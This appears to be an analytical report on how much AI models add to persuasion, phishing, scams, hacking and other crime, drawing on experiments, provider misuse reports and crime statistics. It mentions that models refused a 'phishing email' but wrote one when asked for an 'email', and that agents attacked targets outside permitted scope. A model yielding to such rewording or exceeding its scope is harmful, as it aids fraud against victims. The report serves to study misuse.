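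The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 study again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

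Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in 50 to have such a conversation. The average shift across all voters would be about 0.26 points right afterward and 0.04 points some months later. If human persuaders would otherwise have held the same number of conversations, the AI would add a lasting shift of about 0.03 points.

That could still matter in a very close race, especially if the conversations took place just before the vote. A campaign could also talk to the same people many times, and nobody knows whether the effects would add up. But rival campaigns can use the same models, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. The experiments are good evidence that models can change the minds of people who listen, but they provide much less evidence about how many will listen, which probably matters more for an election.

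### Click rates for phishing emails

The best-known experiment on phishing is now dated because it used models from 2024. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, to receive one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link.

| Email | People who clicked |
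|---|---|
| Control: an ordinary spam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and editing | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, and then wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the team asked for an "email".

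Each group had only about 25 people, so the equal click rates are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the true rate for the AI emails could be nearly 30 percentage points higher or lower than the rate for the experts' email. The study is good evidence that the AI emails worked far better than ordinary spam, but only weak evidence that they worked as well as the experts' email.

More recent studies have used ratings instead of clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that a model had written from public social media data with real phishing emails from the APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing. Participants rated the AI emails as more realistic and less suspicious. However, the APWG emails were ones that somebody had noticed, so the comparison may have left out the most convincing emails written by people.

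*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) covers 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages. Participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases, and they rated the most personalized messages 7.6 points more convincing, on a 100-point scale, than the least personalized. They were predicting what they would do, and people are probably more careful when a researcher has just asked them about an email than when they are clearing an inbox. Neither result replicates the click rates.

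### Equal click rates at a lower price

Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the AI tool's job by hand, and took about 34 minutes to research a person and write to them. The model did it for about four cents, and the team adds a cent for sending each email.

Suppose a fraudster works 40 hours a week and writes to each target individually. With the model, the fraudster still spends a minute on each email. In both cases 54% of recipients click, and, as in the paper's middle estimate, 2.35% of those who click lose an average of $136.

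| | By hand | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per week | 70 | 2,400 |
| Clicks | 38 | 1,296 |
| Victims who lose money | 0.9 | 30 |
| Total losses | about $120 | about $4,100 |

Victims lose about 34 times as much money in total, but a study of click rates would find no uplift, because the model's emails are no better than the fraudster's. Even if filters blocked 90% of the model's emails and recipients were only half as likely to click on the rest, there would be about 1.5 victims a week, compared with 0.9 from emails written by hand.

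Lower costs also make it profitable to target people with too little money to justify individual research by a human. Each email brings in about $1.73 on average. Without the model, a fraudster spends 34 minutes on each one. At $5.47 an hour, the paper's figure for what the fraudster could earn in an ordinary job in Russia, that time is worth about $3.10, so the email loses money. With the model, the time and running costs come to about 14 cents.

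Heiding and colleagues estimated the up-front cost of building their tool at about $16,000, so in the middle estimate a fraudster would need roughly 10,000 targets to break even. Coding agents have probably made such a tool cheaper to build since then.

In the experiment, the price gap was smaller than these figures suggest. The experts wrote one email, about research jobs, that suited all 24 people in their group, so half an hour of work came to little more than a minute per person. A fraudster whose targets have a lot in common can do the same without AI. The model saves the most when the targets have little in common, because one email won't suit them all.

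### Scams that last for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster befriends the victim over weeks of messages and then suggests a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the friendship stage. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted with a person and an AI agent, believing both were human. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) complied with the AI's request, and four (18%) complied with the human's. Volunteers also trusted the AI more.

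The sample is small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. They lacked the experience of professional scammers and weren't working under threat, as many scammers are, so the AI probably wouldn't beat real scammers by as much. Still, it kept up a false identity for a week, whereas Claude lost some of its influence within ten quiz questions. The scam partner gave people little reason to think it was lying until it asked for something, and even then the request was harmless.

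Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. About 87% of the staff in one division they examined did the early conversational work, which a model could do instead. But insiders reported that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model, and that senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim hands over money. Whether a model saves money therefore depends on whom it replaces, because skilled people are usually expensive while forced labour can be very cheap. If model prices keep falling, price will become less of an obstacle.

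### Hacking with and without a model

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes Meta's test of whether Llama 3 405B helped people hack. The volunteers were 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts and half in technical jobs but without security expertise. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both the search engine and the model. Meta reported no significant uplift for either group.

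The design makes that result hard to interpret. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have raised the later scores, or tiredness lowered them. The two challenges may also have differed in difficulty. An hour is little time to learn an unfamiliar tool, and users of a 2024 chatbot still had to do most of the work themselves.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, a current coding agent, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model chosen partly because it seldom refused hacking work. The researchers formed 20 pairs of people with similar hacking experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to the agent. Everyone had eight hours to find and exploit weaknesses in a copy of the same practice network. Experts then scored each proven weakness for severity. The agent also attempted the task once by itself.

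| Result | People without the model | People with the model | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Broke into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked targets outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. People with the model were also 4.3 times as likely to get past the outer, internet-facing part of the network. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is roughly 1.5 to 13, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

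The model helped typical participants much more than the best ones. The median score was 13 without the model and 56.5 with it, but the highest score was 158 without it and 135 with it. If the same holds for criminals, the model would mainly increase the number of capable attackers and would help the most capable ones less.

The agent alone found more weaknesses than the average person in either group but never reached the internal network. People with the model stepped in 1,131 times in total, most often to tell it what to do next. Their guidance may explain why they got further, although the agent's only solo run may have failed by chance. Stronger models may need less guidance, as Claude Mythos Preview did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks.

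Straying outside the permitted area did not lower anyone's score. The people with the model did so 505 times and the others 8 times, though four participants made most of those attempts. Real attackers don't need permission, but scanning machines indiscriminately can set off alarms, so the model's advantage might be smaller against a network whose owners were watching for intruders.

There is much less evidence about beginners. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a systems engineer with no hacking experience used an AI hacking tool and solved four of five competition challenges. But the engineer was the only participant and also a researcher on the study, and no similar beginner tried the challenges without the tool.

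The comparison group in Yu and colleagues' trial is also becoming less realistic. The team surveyed 167 people who had experience testing networks for weaknesses, and 95% had used AI tools for this work in the past year. The trial therefore can't show how much a new model adds to the ones people already use.

### How price and volume add to harm

In all three fields, a model can add risk even if it only matches a human:

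expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average harm per success

Most of the experiments measure only the chance that an attempt succeeds, but a model can also raise the number of attempts, as in the phishing example. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down to human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, but unlike a debater, a program can hold thousands of conversations at once. In hacking, an agent that stays in the outer part of a network might still do a lot of damage if someone can cheaply run it against thousands of poorly protected networks.

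Several things can stop harm from rising as fast as the number of attempts. Propagandists need accounts and an audience, and people have only so much attention. Fraudsters need ways to deliver messages and launder money. Spam filters may also improve. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. That is promising, but 18 emails are too few to tell whether a filter would wrongly block too much legitimate mail. Even a 1% error rate would annoy people who receive a hundred emails a day.

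An attacker may also have money but too few skilled people. For example, a propagandist who can't find enough fluent speakers of a language may gain a lot from a model, even if each message costs as much as one written by a person.

### Volunteers and practice targets

Consenting volunteers differ from real victims, but this affects comparisons between groups less than estimates of how often an attack would succeed in everyday life. Participants in the phishing study had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", which may have made them more likely to click. Some may never have opened the email, since 41 of the 101 showed no activity. Both problems affected every group, so they distort the 54% figure more than the comparison between the AI and the experts.

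However, some features of the persuasion studies favoured the model. Participants had agreed to read and reply, which helps a model because its strength is writing a lot of text. Someone who glances at a phone for ten seconds would see little of that text. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers, as a professional might. They were also strangers to the participants, whereas people often get advice from someone they know and trust.

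Practice networks have a similar problem. Because nothing real was at stake, Yu and colleagues could count every weakness that participants exploited, but a score from such a network doesn't show how many companies the same person could break into. Researchers also have to stop before anyone gets hurt. Heiding and colleagues could record a click but could not try to steal from the person who clicked, so they used figures from legitimate online marketing to estimate how often a click leads to a loss. Their results depend heavily on that rate. For a fraudster who could otherwise earn the average US wage, fully automated phishing loses about $11 an hour at the lowest rate they considered and earns about $310 an hour at the highest.

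## What providers see on their own systems

The companies that run chatbots have records of people who, unlike volunteers in an experiment, are trying to steal, spy or deceive. Several publish reports on the misuse they find.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of misuse from its own detection tools and enforcement staff, from partner organisations and from public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

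A provider can read what a user asked and what the model answered. If the model was working as an agent, the provider can also see which commands it ran and what they returned, sometimes including stolen files that identify the victims. The provider may see a propaganda campaign while people are still planning it, whereas a social media company usually notices only once the posts are circulating. But the provider can no longer follow the campaign once it goes live, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

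These records rarely show what the person would have done without the model. Suppose a log shows that a criminal asked for a program that steals passwords and got one that worked. Without the model, the criminal might have written the program in a day, bought one or given up. The model adds almost nothing in the first case and a lot in the last, but the log would be the same in all three.

### A year of banned accounts

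Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques described in the summary, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

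The score adds the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplying would put the risk at zero because the user meant no harm, but adding still counts the model's contribution and the impact.

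That makes the score useful for deciding which accounts deserve attention. Guru and colleagues point out that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and an account can score highly without having harmed anyone.

Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. 560 users (67%) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call this movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. The finding is partly circular because their scoring gives such techniques a high weight.

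The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Users' technical skill is part of that score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest (0.28 squared). Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks without becoming more skilled.

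### Other explanations for the rise

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection by Anthropic may have contributed to the rise. If the mix of attackers using Claude had stayed the same all year, detection could explain the whole rise only if a riskier account's chance of ending up in the study, relative to a low-risk account's, had become about 2.5 times as high. That would be a big change in six months, so detection alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

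The choice of accounts could also have affected the results. An agent's list of commands usually shows more about an attack than a few questions to a chatbot, so a shift towards agents could have made more of the serious attacks detailed enough to include. Four in five of the users misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But people who used only the chat interface had about the same risk scores as those who used coding agents, which suggests that this effect was small.

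The scoring method may be a bigger problem. It relies partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, automated systems that label suspicious activity. If Anthropic changed the classifiers during the year, or if the summaries became more thorough, the same behaviour could have scored higher in February than in the previous April. Anthropic could check this by rescoring a mix of accounts from both halves of the year with one fixed method, without telling the graders the dates.

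A small change in scores can also greatly change the share of accounts above the cut-off if many accounts are close to it. If the scores follow a bell curve, that share rises from 33% to 56% when the average increases by a little over half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 10 points, that would be about 6 points out of 100. Some other results hardly changed. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

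Claude's users may have become more dangerous without hackers overall becoming more dangerous. As Claude got better at programming, experienced hackers may have switched to it from other tools. Anthropic would then see more of them even if their total number stayed the same.

Some evidence points to a real change in what people used Claude for. Searching for user accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated theft of data 6.2% more common, while developing attack tools became 12% less common. Models also became much better at hacking over this period, so attackers very likely relied on them for more of the work. The rise is probably partly real, but its size is unreliable, and it reflects how worrying the activity looked rather than how much harm the model added.

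The weak link with skill has more than one explanation too. Claude may have let beginners do an expert's work. Investigators may also be unable to judge skill accurately when the model has written most of the code, and measurement errors weaken any correlation. Or the most skilled users may have avoided being caught. The controlled trial by Yu and colleagues, in which an agent helped typical participants much more than the best ones, is better evidence that models narrow the skill gap.

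### An agent that ran much of the attack

The highest-scoring user in the study was behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic suspects a state sponsored the campaign. The attackers connected Claude Code to existing security-testing software and had it carry out much of the operation. Claude Code ran commands, interpreted the results and chose the next step, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

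It scored the maximum of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to how the agent combined its techniques, with little waiting for a person between stages.

A model that writes one program should be compared with a programmer or an existing program, but one that runs much of a campaign should be compared with a team of hackers. Many governments already have such teams, while most lone criminals do not, so the same agent could add much more to what a lone criminal can do than to what a government can do.

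By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers in every class it investigated working this way, partly because anyone can now download software that provides much of the setup. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. More autonomy did not always mean more damage, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### What the same people could do before

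Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, which Anthropic judges by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The company's logs are good evidence of what happened with AI, but it relies mainly on its investigators' judgement to estimate what would have happened without it. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so they aren't evidence of how common such misuse is.

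In one case, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The spies reached some people through hotel WiFi, using a method that Microsoft's threat researchers described in July 2026.

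Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports linking these spies to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Those governments also blame the group for the 2020 SolarWinds breach, which reached several US government departments two years before ChatGPT came out. So the group could already break into well-defended networks and write its own malware.

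Claude probably added speed. Spies have long had to replace their tools once defenders learned to recognise them, and this takes skilled work. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. Measuring the uplift requires knowing how many days the group took to replace a detected tool before and after it started using AI. Security companies that have followed the group for years may be able to estimate this, but Anthropic's logs cover only the period with AI.

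The criminal case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

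ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and Anthropic accepts that this kind of crime already existed. Some of the most striking numbers are also weak evidence of uplift. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside, but an ordinary script can do that without AI. The three-hour figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the same people's earlier break-ins took.

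A more convincing sign of uplift is that the affiliates often seem not to have understood the systems they broke into. They gave the agent a general goal and left it to work out the details. Without the agent, they would have had to learn each system, find someone who knew it, or move on to an easier victim. Those who chose easier victims might still have made money, but they would have stolen from different companies, and probably fewer.

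Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. In its view, the economics have changed because agents now do work that used to require a team. This is still uplift because, as in the phishing example, an attacker who can make many more attempts can cause more harm without any new ability.

### Better comparisons from the same records

Providers learn more from logs that show a user lacked a necessary skill. Anthropic describes a user, apparently working for Chinese state security, who tried to recruit informants in Syria without speaking Arabic. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The user could not have held those conversations alone. But an intelligence service can hire interpreters, so Claude may have saved it some time and money rather than made the operation possible.

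Providers could also compare the pace of a group's attacks before and after a ban. If the attacks slowed after the ban and sped up again once the group regained access, the model was probably contributing substantially to them. If they continued at the same pace, the group either didn't need the model or had found a replacement. A provider can't see what a group does after banning it, so it would need help from companies that can observe the victims.

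Many bans are too easy to get around for this to work well. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A French-speaking activist who hacked political organisations ran a campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A provider could still learn something from bans that held for a few weeks, particularly if it published the cases in which nothing changed as well as those in which the attacks stopped.

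### A dating scam with thousands of false identities

Fraud is often easier to measure than hacking, because much of it consists of sending messages. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps, where users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks, the studio used more than 4,700 false identities to send about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users.

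That is nearly 170,000 messages a day. If a hired worker could write 800 a day, the studio would have needed about 210 workers. It did hire some people, mainly for tasks Claude could not do, such as video calls, and roughly one profile in four belonged to a real person. So it could have run the scam with people alone, but probably on a smaller scale or at a higher cost.

Anthropic's figures show how many people the scam reached but not how much money they lost. No single conversation revealed the deception. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude almost always stayed in character.

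OpenAI has found less dramatic changes in how scammers work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing work more efficient and less prone to error. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of another Cambodian operation that ran romance, investment and fake-police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. These are old kinds of fraud. The model may have helped the scammers reach more people, but a list of their requests can't show how many more.

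### Propaganda that few people saw

Providers can sometimes judge the effect of propaganda from what happened outside their systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories cover content that spread further. Anthropic investigated the first three operations in the table, and OpenAI investigated the last.

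| Operation | Main use of the model | Category | How it tried to reach people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Writing posts in batches of 50 | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Writing and rewriting articles | Two | About 70 websites and linked social media accounts |
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff management | Four | A radio station that already existed |
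| Russian campaign in Latin America | Internal reports | Five | A front organisation with local employees |

The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people read them. The model greatly increased the amount of propaganda without adding much observable harm. The Russian campaign in Central Africa spread further because it had a radio station, which the Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017.

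OpenAI described the Latin American campaign in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. The campaign was the first Category Five operation the company had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the front organisation's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

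The model made some contribution, since the operators also used it to forge leaked documents. But counting this as a Category Five harm caused by AI would credit ChatGPT with the work of a whole organisation. Some of the evidence of success also comes from the operators' own reports to their boss, which they had a reason to exaggerate.

Other operations in 2026 achieved very little. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against US data centres and OpenAI itself. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no engagement, and it found no evidence of "meaningful breakout". OpenAI rated the campaign Category One because the activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading.

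These results are consistent with the experiments on persuasion, in which models could change people's minds, but only if people listened. They may also understate how effective AI propaganda would be if nobody intervened, because Anthropic banned several of the accounts before the operators could build an audience.

### Google's evidence of new abilities

Google has reported a clearer change in what attackers do. Up to January 2025, government-backed hackers and criminals used its Gemini models mostly to be more productive, according to Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence. That November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described real attacks with new malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running.

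This malware works in a new way, but it isn't necessarily more harmful. Criminals could disguise malware before they had language models, and a program that has to contact a model gives defenders something extra to look for. To show uplift, Google would need evidence that the new malware gets past defences more often than older kinds, or that it costs less to make.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. It also reported that Google had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a previously unknown flaw) that Google believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

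This is stronger evidence of new capability than a scam email in better English, because few criminals can find and exploit an unknown flaw. In a similar case from Anthropic, a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to look for flaws in security products and found several that nobody had known about. Neither case proves that the attackers needed AI to succeed, because people found such flaws long before language models existed, and criminals have been able to buy them.

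OpenAI's reports of more efficient scammers are consistent with Google's reports of AI-built attacks. Scammers already know how to lie to people and mainly need more time, whereas many hackers lack the expertise to find a new flaw. Google can also look beyond its own model's logs and study attacks by people who never used Gemini, because its subsidiary Mandiant helps organisations recover from break-ins.

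### Use that nobody can see

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, neither its developer nor any other company receives their requests, so no provider's records can show how much people misuse these models.

Investigators sometimes find traces of AI use in malware. According to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, Google's November 2025 research found malware that used Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Investigators who examine malware on a victim's computer can learn which model it calls, but not whether its author used another model to plan the attack or write the code.

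A consultant who was probably working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used models running on the customer's own computers to write reports on people. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this didn't stop the system, and Anthropic can't see what those models produce.

Providers can't see everything even on the models they host. Some customers have agreements that prevent their conversations from being stored. Others reach a model through unauthorised resellers who mix many people's requests together. Hackers also steal access keys, so their activity looks like a legitimate customer's. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so each provider may see only part of an operation.

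Trends in the number of banned accounts are hard to interpret, especially when safeguards change. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases in its September report, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. Strong safeguards may have deterred attackers, or they may have done the same work with other models.

Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, 800 of whom use hosted models, and providers catch and ban a quarter of those users, or 200 people. A year later there are 1,500 attackers, but stricter safeguards have driven most of them to downloaded models and only 600 still use hosted ones. If providers again catch a quarter, they ban 150 people. Bans have fallen by 25% even though the number of attackers has risen by 50%.

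## Crime figures and the share that involves AI

Crime figures count what happened to victims, so they include attacks made with downloaded models, which providers can't see. They also go back further than chatbots, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 roughly divides the years before chatbots from the years after. But few victims know whether a criminal used AI, and until recently the official forms had no question about it.

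### Online fraud in the United States

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers more than a million complaints from victims of online crime. The victims reported losing $20.9 billion, about 85% of it to fraud.

| Year | Reported losses | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
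| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses were already rising fast before chatbots. They grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. In dollars, they rose by more in the second period, $3.5 billion a year compared with $3.1 billion. AI may still have had an effect, since losses might have levelled off without it, but there is no sudden jump that would be hard to explain any other way.

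In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints that mention AI. It counted 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses. The label covers cloned voices and fake videos as well as chatbots, and there are no earlier figures to show a trend.

The label can both overcount and undercount crimes that involve AI. It applies to any complaint that refers to AI, so it could include someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme in which people wrote every message. It leaves out victims who chatted with a model for weeks and thought it was a person. AI is also easier to notice in some crimes than in others, and an email shows little sign of whether a person or a model wrote it. The label covers 7% of losses to investment scams, which often use fake videos of celebrities, but only 1% of losses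 to business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments.

The FBI says investment scams cost over $8 billion in total, and takes the gap between that and the $632 million as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most of the scams didn't use AI. The FBI also says scam centres staffed by trafficked workers are behind most cryptocurrency investment fraud, and those centres can operate without an AI model.

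Changes in how crimes are recorded can affect the figures more than AI plausibly could. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36% overall, but those from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Criminals probably didn't change their targets that abruptly, so much of the rise likely comes from changes in how the FBI recorded age or type of crime.

### New losses or old ones by new means

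A scam that involves AI adds to the total if it would not have happened without AI. If the same criminal would have taken the same money with a message written without AI, the technology has only replaced an older method. These two cases are hard to tell apart in the FBI's figures.

| Assumption about the $893 million | Losses in 2025 without AI | Rise from 2024 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All of it was new | $20.0 billion | 20% |
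| Half of it was new | $20.4 billion | 23% |
| All of it replaced other fraud | $20.9 billion | 26% |

The calculation subtracts AI-related losses from the 2025 total but not from the 2024 total, because nobody recorded them in 2024. The first row therefore attributes as much of 2025's growth to AI as possible. Even so, the rows differ by only six percentage points, while actual growth ranged from 21% to 33% in the previous two years. Growth of either 20% or 26% would have been unsurprising, so the total isn't enough to tell which assumption is right.

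Losses rose by $4.3 billion in 2025, and the losses labelled as involving AI came to $893 million, about a fifth of that. If the labels were accurate, other causes would account for at least about four-fifths of the rise. But if victims noticed AI in only a fifth of the losses that involved it, fraud involving AI would have cost about $4.5 billion, which is more than the entire rise. How much of the rise AI could explain depends mostly on how much AI goes unnoticed, and nobody has measured that.

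In many real cases, AI will add only part of the harm. If a scammer who would have taken $5,000 from someone takes $8,000 with a model's help, AI has added $3,000.

A second year of labelled complaints will help show whether AI scams add to other scams or replace them, but only to a limited extent. In 2025, 4,356 complaints about investment scams mentioned AI and 68,628 did not. Suppose the number that mention AI doubles in 2026 and nothing else affects the figures. If the extra AI scams are new, the total will rise by 6%. If they replace other scams, the total will stay the same and the number that don't mention AI will fall to 64,272. However, the second pattern would also appear if criminals did nothing different and victims became better at recognising AI. Since complaints about investment scams rose by 52% in 2025, a 6% change would also be easy to miss.

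### British scams that rose and fell

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, doesn't count AI cases, but it divides scams more usefully. In one group, a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts or means to pay, such as a supplier, a boss or the police. In the other, which includes fake investments, fake goods and false romances, the victim knowingly pays a stranger who turns out to be dishonest.

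| Losses to scams in which the victim made the payment | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal poses as someone the victim trusts | £284 million | £160 million | £139 million |
| Victim pays a dishonest seller, adviser or lover | £299 million | £324 million | £437 million |
| Total | £583 million | £484 million | £576 million |

The total in 2025 was almost the same as in 2021 because a £138 million rise in one kind of scam offset most of a £145 million fall in the other. Some criminals may have moved from one kind to the other, but the two changes may also have separate causes. UK Finance credits the fall to customer education and to warnings and checks on the payee's name, which don't help when the victim intends to pay the person named.

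Losses to fraudsters posing as bosses fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million, and losses to those posing as police or bank staff fell by 18%, even though cloned voices should be most useful for impersonating a boss or a bank. Losses from break-ins to telephone banking accounts fell to a record low of £7.9 million. UK Finance says that voice-recognition software remains effective at protecting these accounts, though fewer people now bank by phone. Either criminals made little use of cloned voices in these crimes, or the defences improved more than the attacks did.

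The scams that grew are ones where a chatbot could plausibly help, because they involve long conversations and persuasive adverts. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% and losses to romance scams by 23%, both to record levels. AI could have contributed to these increases, but UK Finance attributes the growth in investment scams to a rise in fraudulent adverts on social media. Victims can take years to realise they have been cheated, so many cases recorded in 2025 began earlier, and AI-assisted scams that began in 2025 may not appear in the figures until 2027.

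Banks also use AI to stop scams, so an increase in attempts may not show up in the number that succeed. In a foreword to the same report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say scam attempts at nine British institutions rose 62% in 2025. Successful scams across UK Finance's members rose only 7%. The two figures cover different sets of banks, and BioCatch sells the detection software, so the comparison is rough. If it is even partly right, most of the extra attempts failed, and some of the cost of AI-assisted fraud appears in banks' security budgets instead of in victims' losses.

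### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds sexual abuse images of children online and has them removed. Its analysts look at the material themselves, so its figures don't depend on what victims notice. The analysts can still miss AI images, because the most realistic ones look like photographs and an analyst may recognise one as fake only by knowing the child.

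There was already a large amount of child sexual abuse material before the current AI models. The IWF confirmed about 252,000 reports in 2021. The number rose to 291,730 in 2024 (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026) and 311,610 in 2025 (IWF, *Annual Report 2025*). Of the 2025 reports, 491 contained realistic AI material, up from 193 the year before (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). AI appeared in about one report in 630, and the extra 298 reports make up 1.5% of the overall increase from 2024 to 2025. AI's share of images could be different, because a single report can lead to one image or to many.

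The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 3,443 criminal AI videos in 2025 and 13 in 2024, a rise of 26,385%. AI videos were about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos recorded that year in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. Of the AI videos, 65% were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

Yet the combined number of AI images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If that total includes all the videos, the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Much of the rise in video may therefore come from people switching from AI images to AI videos as the tools improved.

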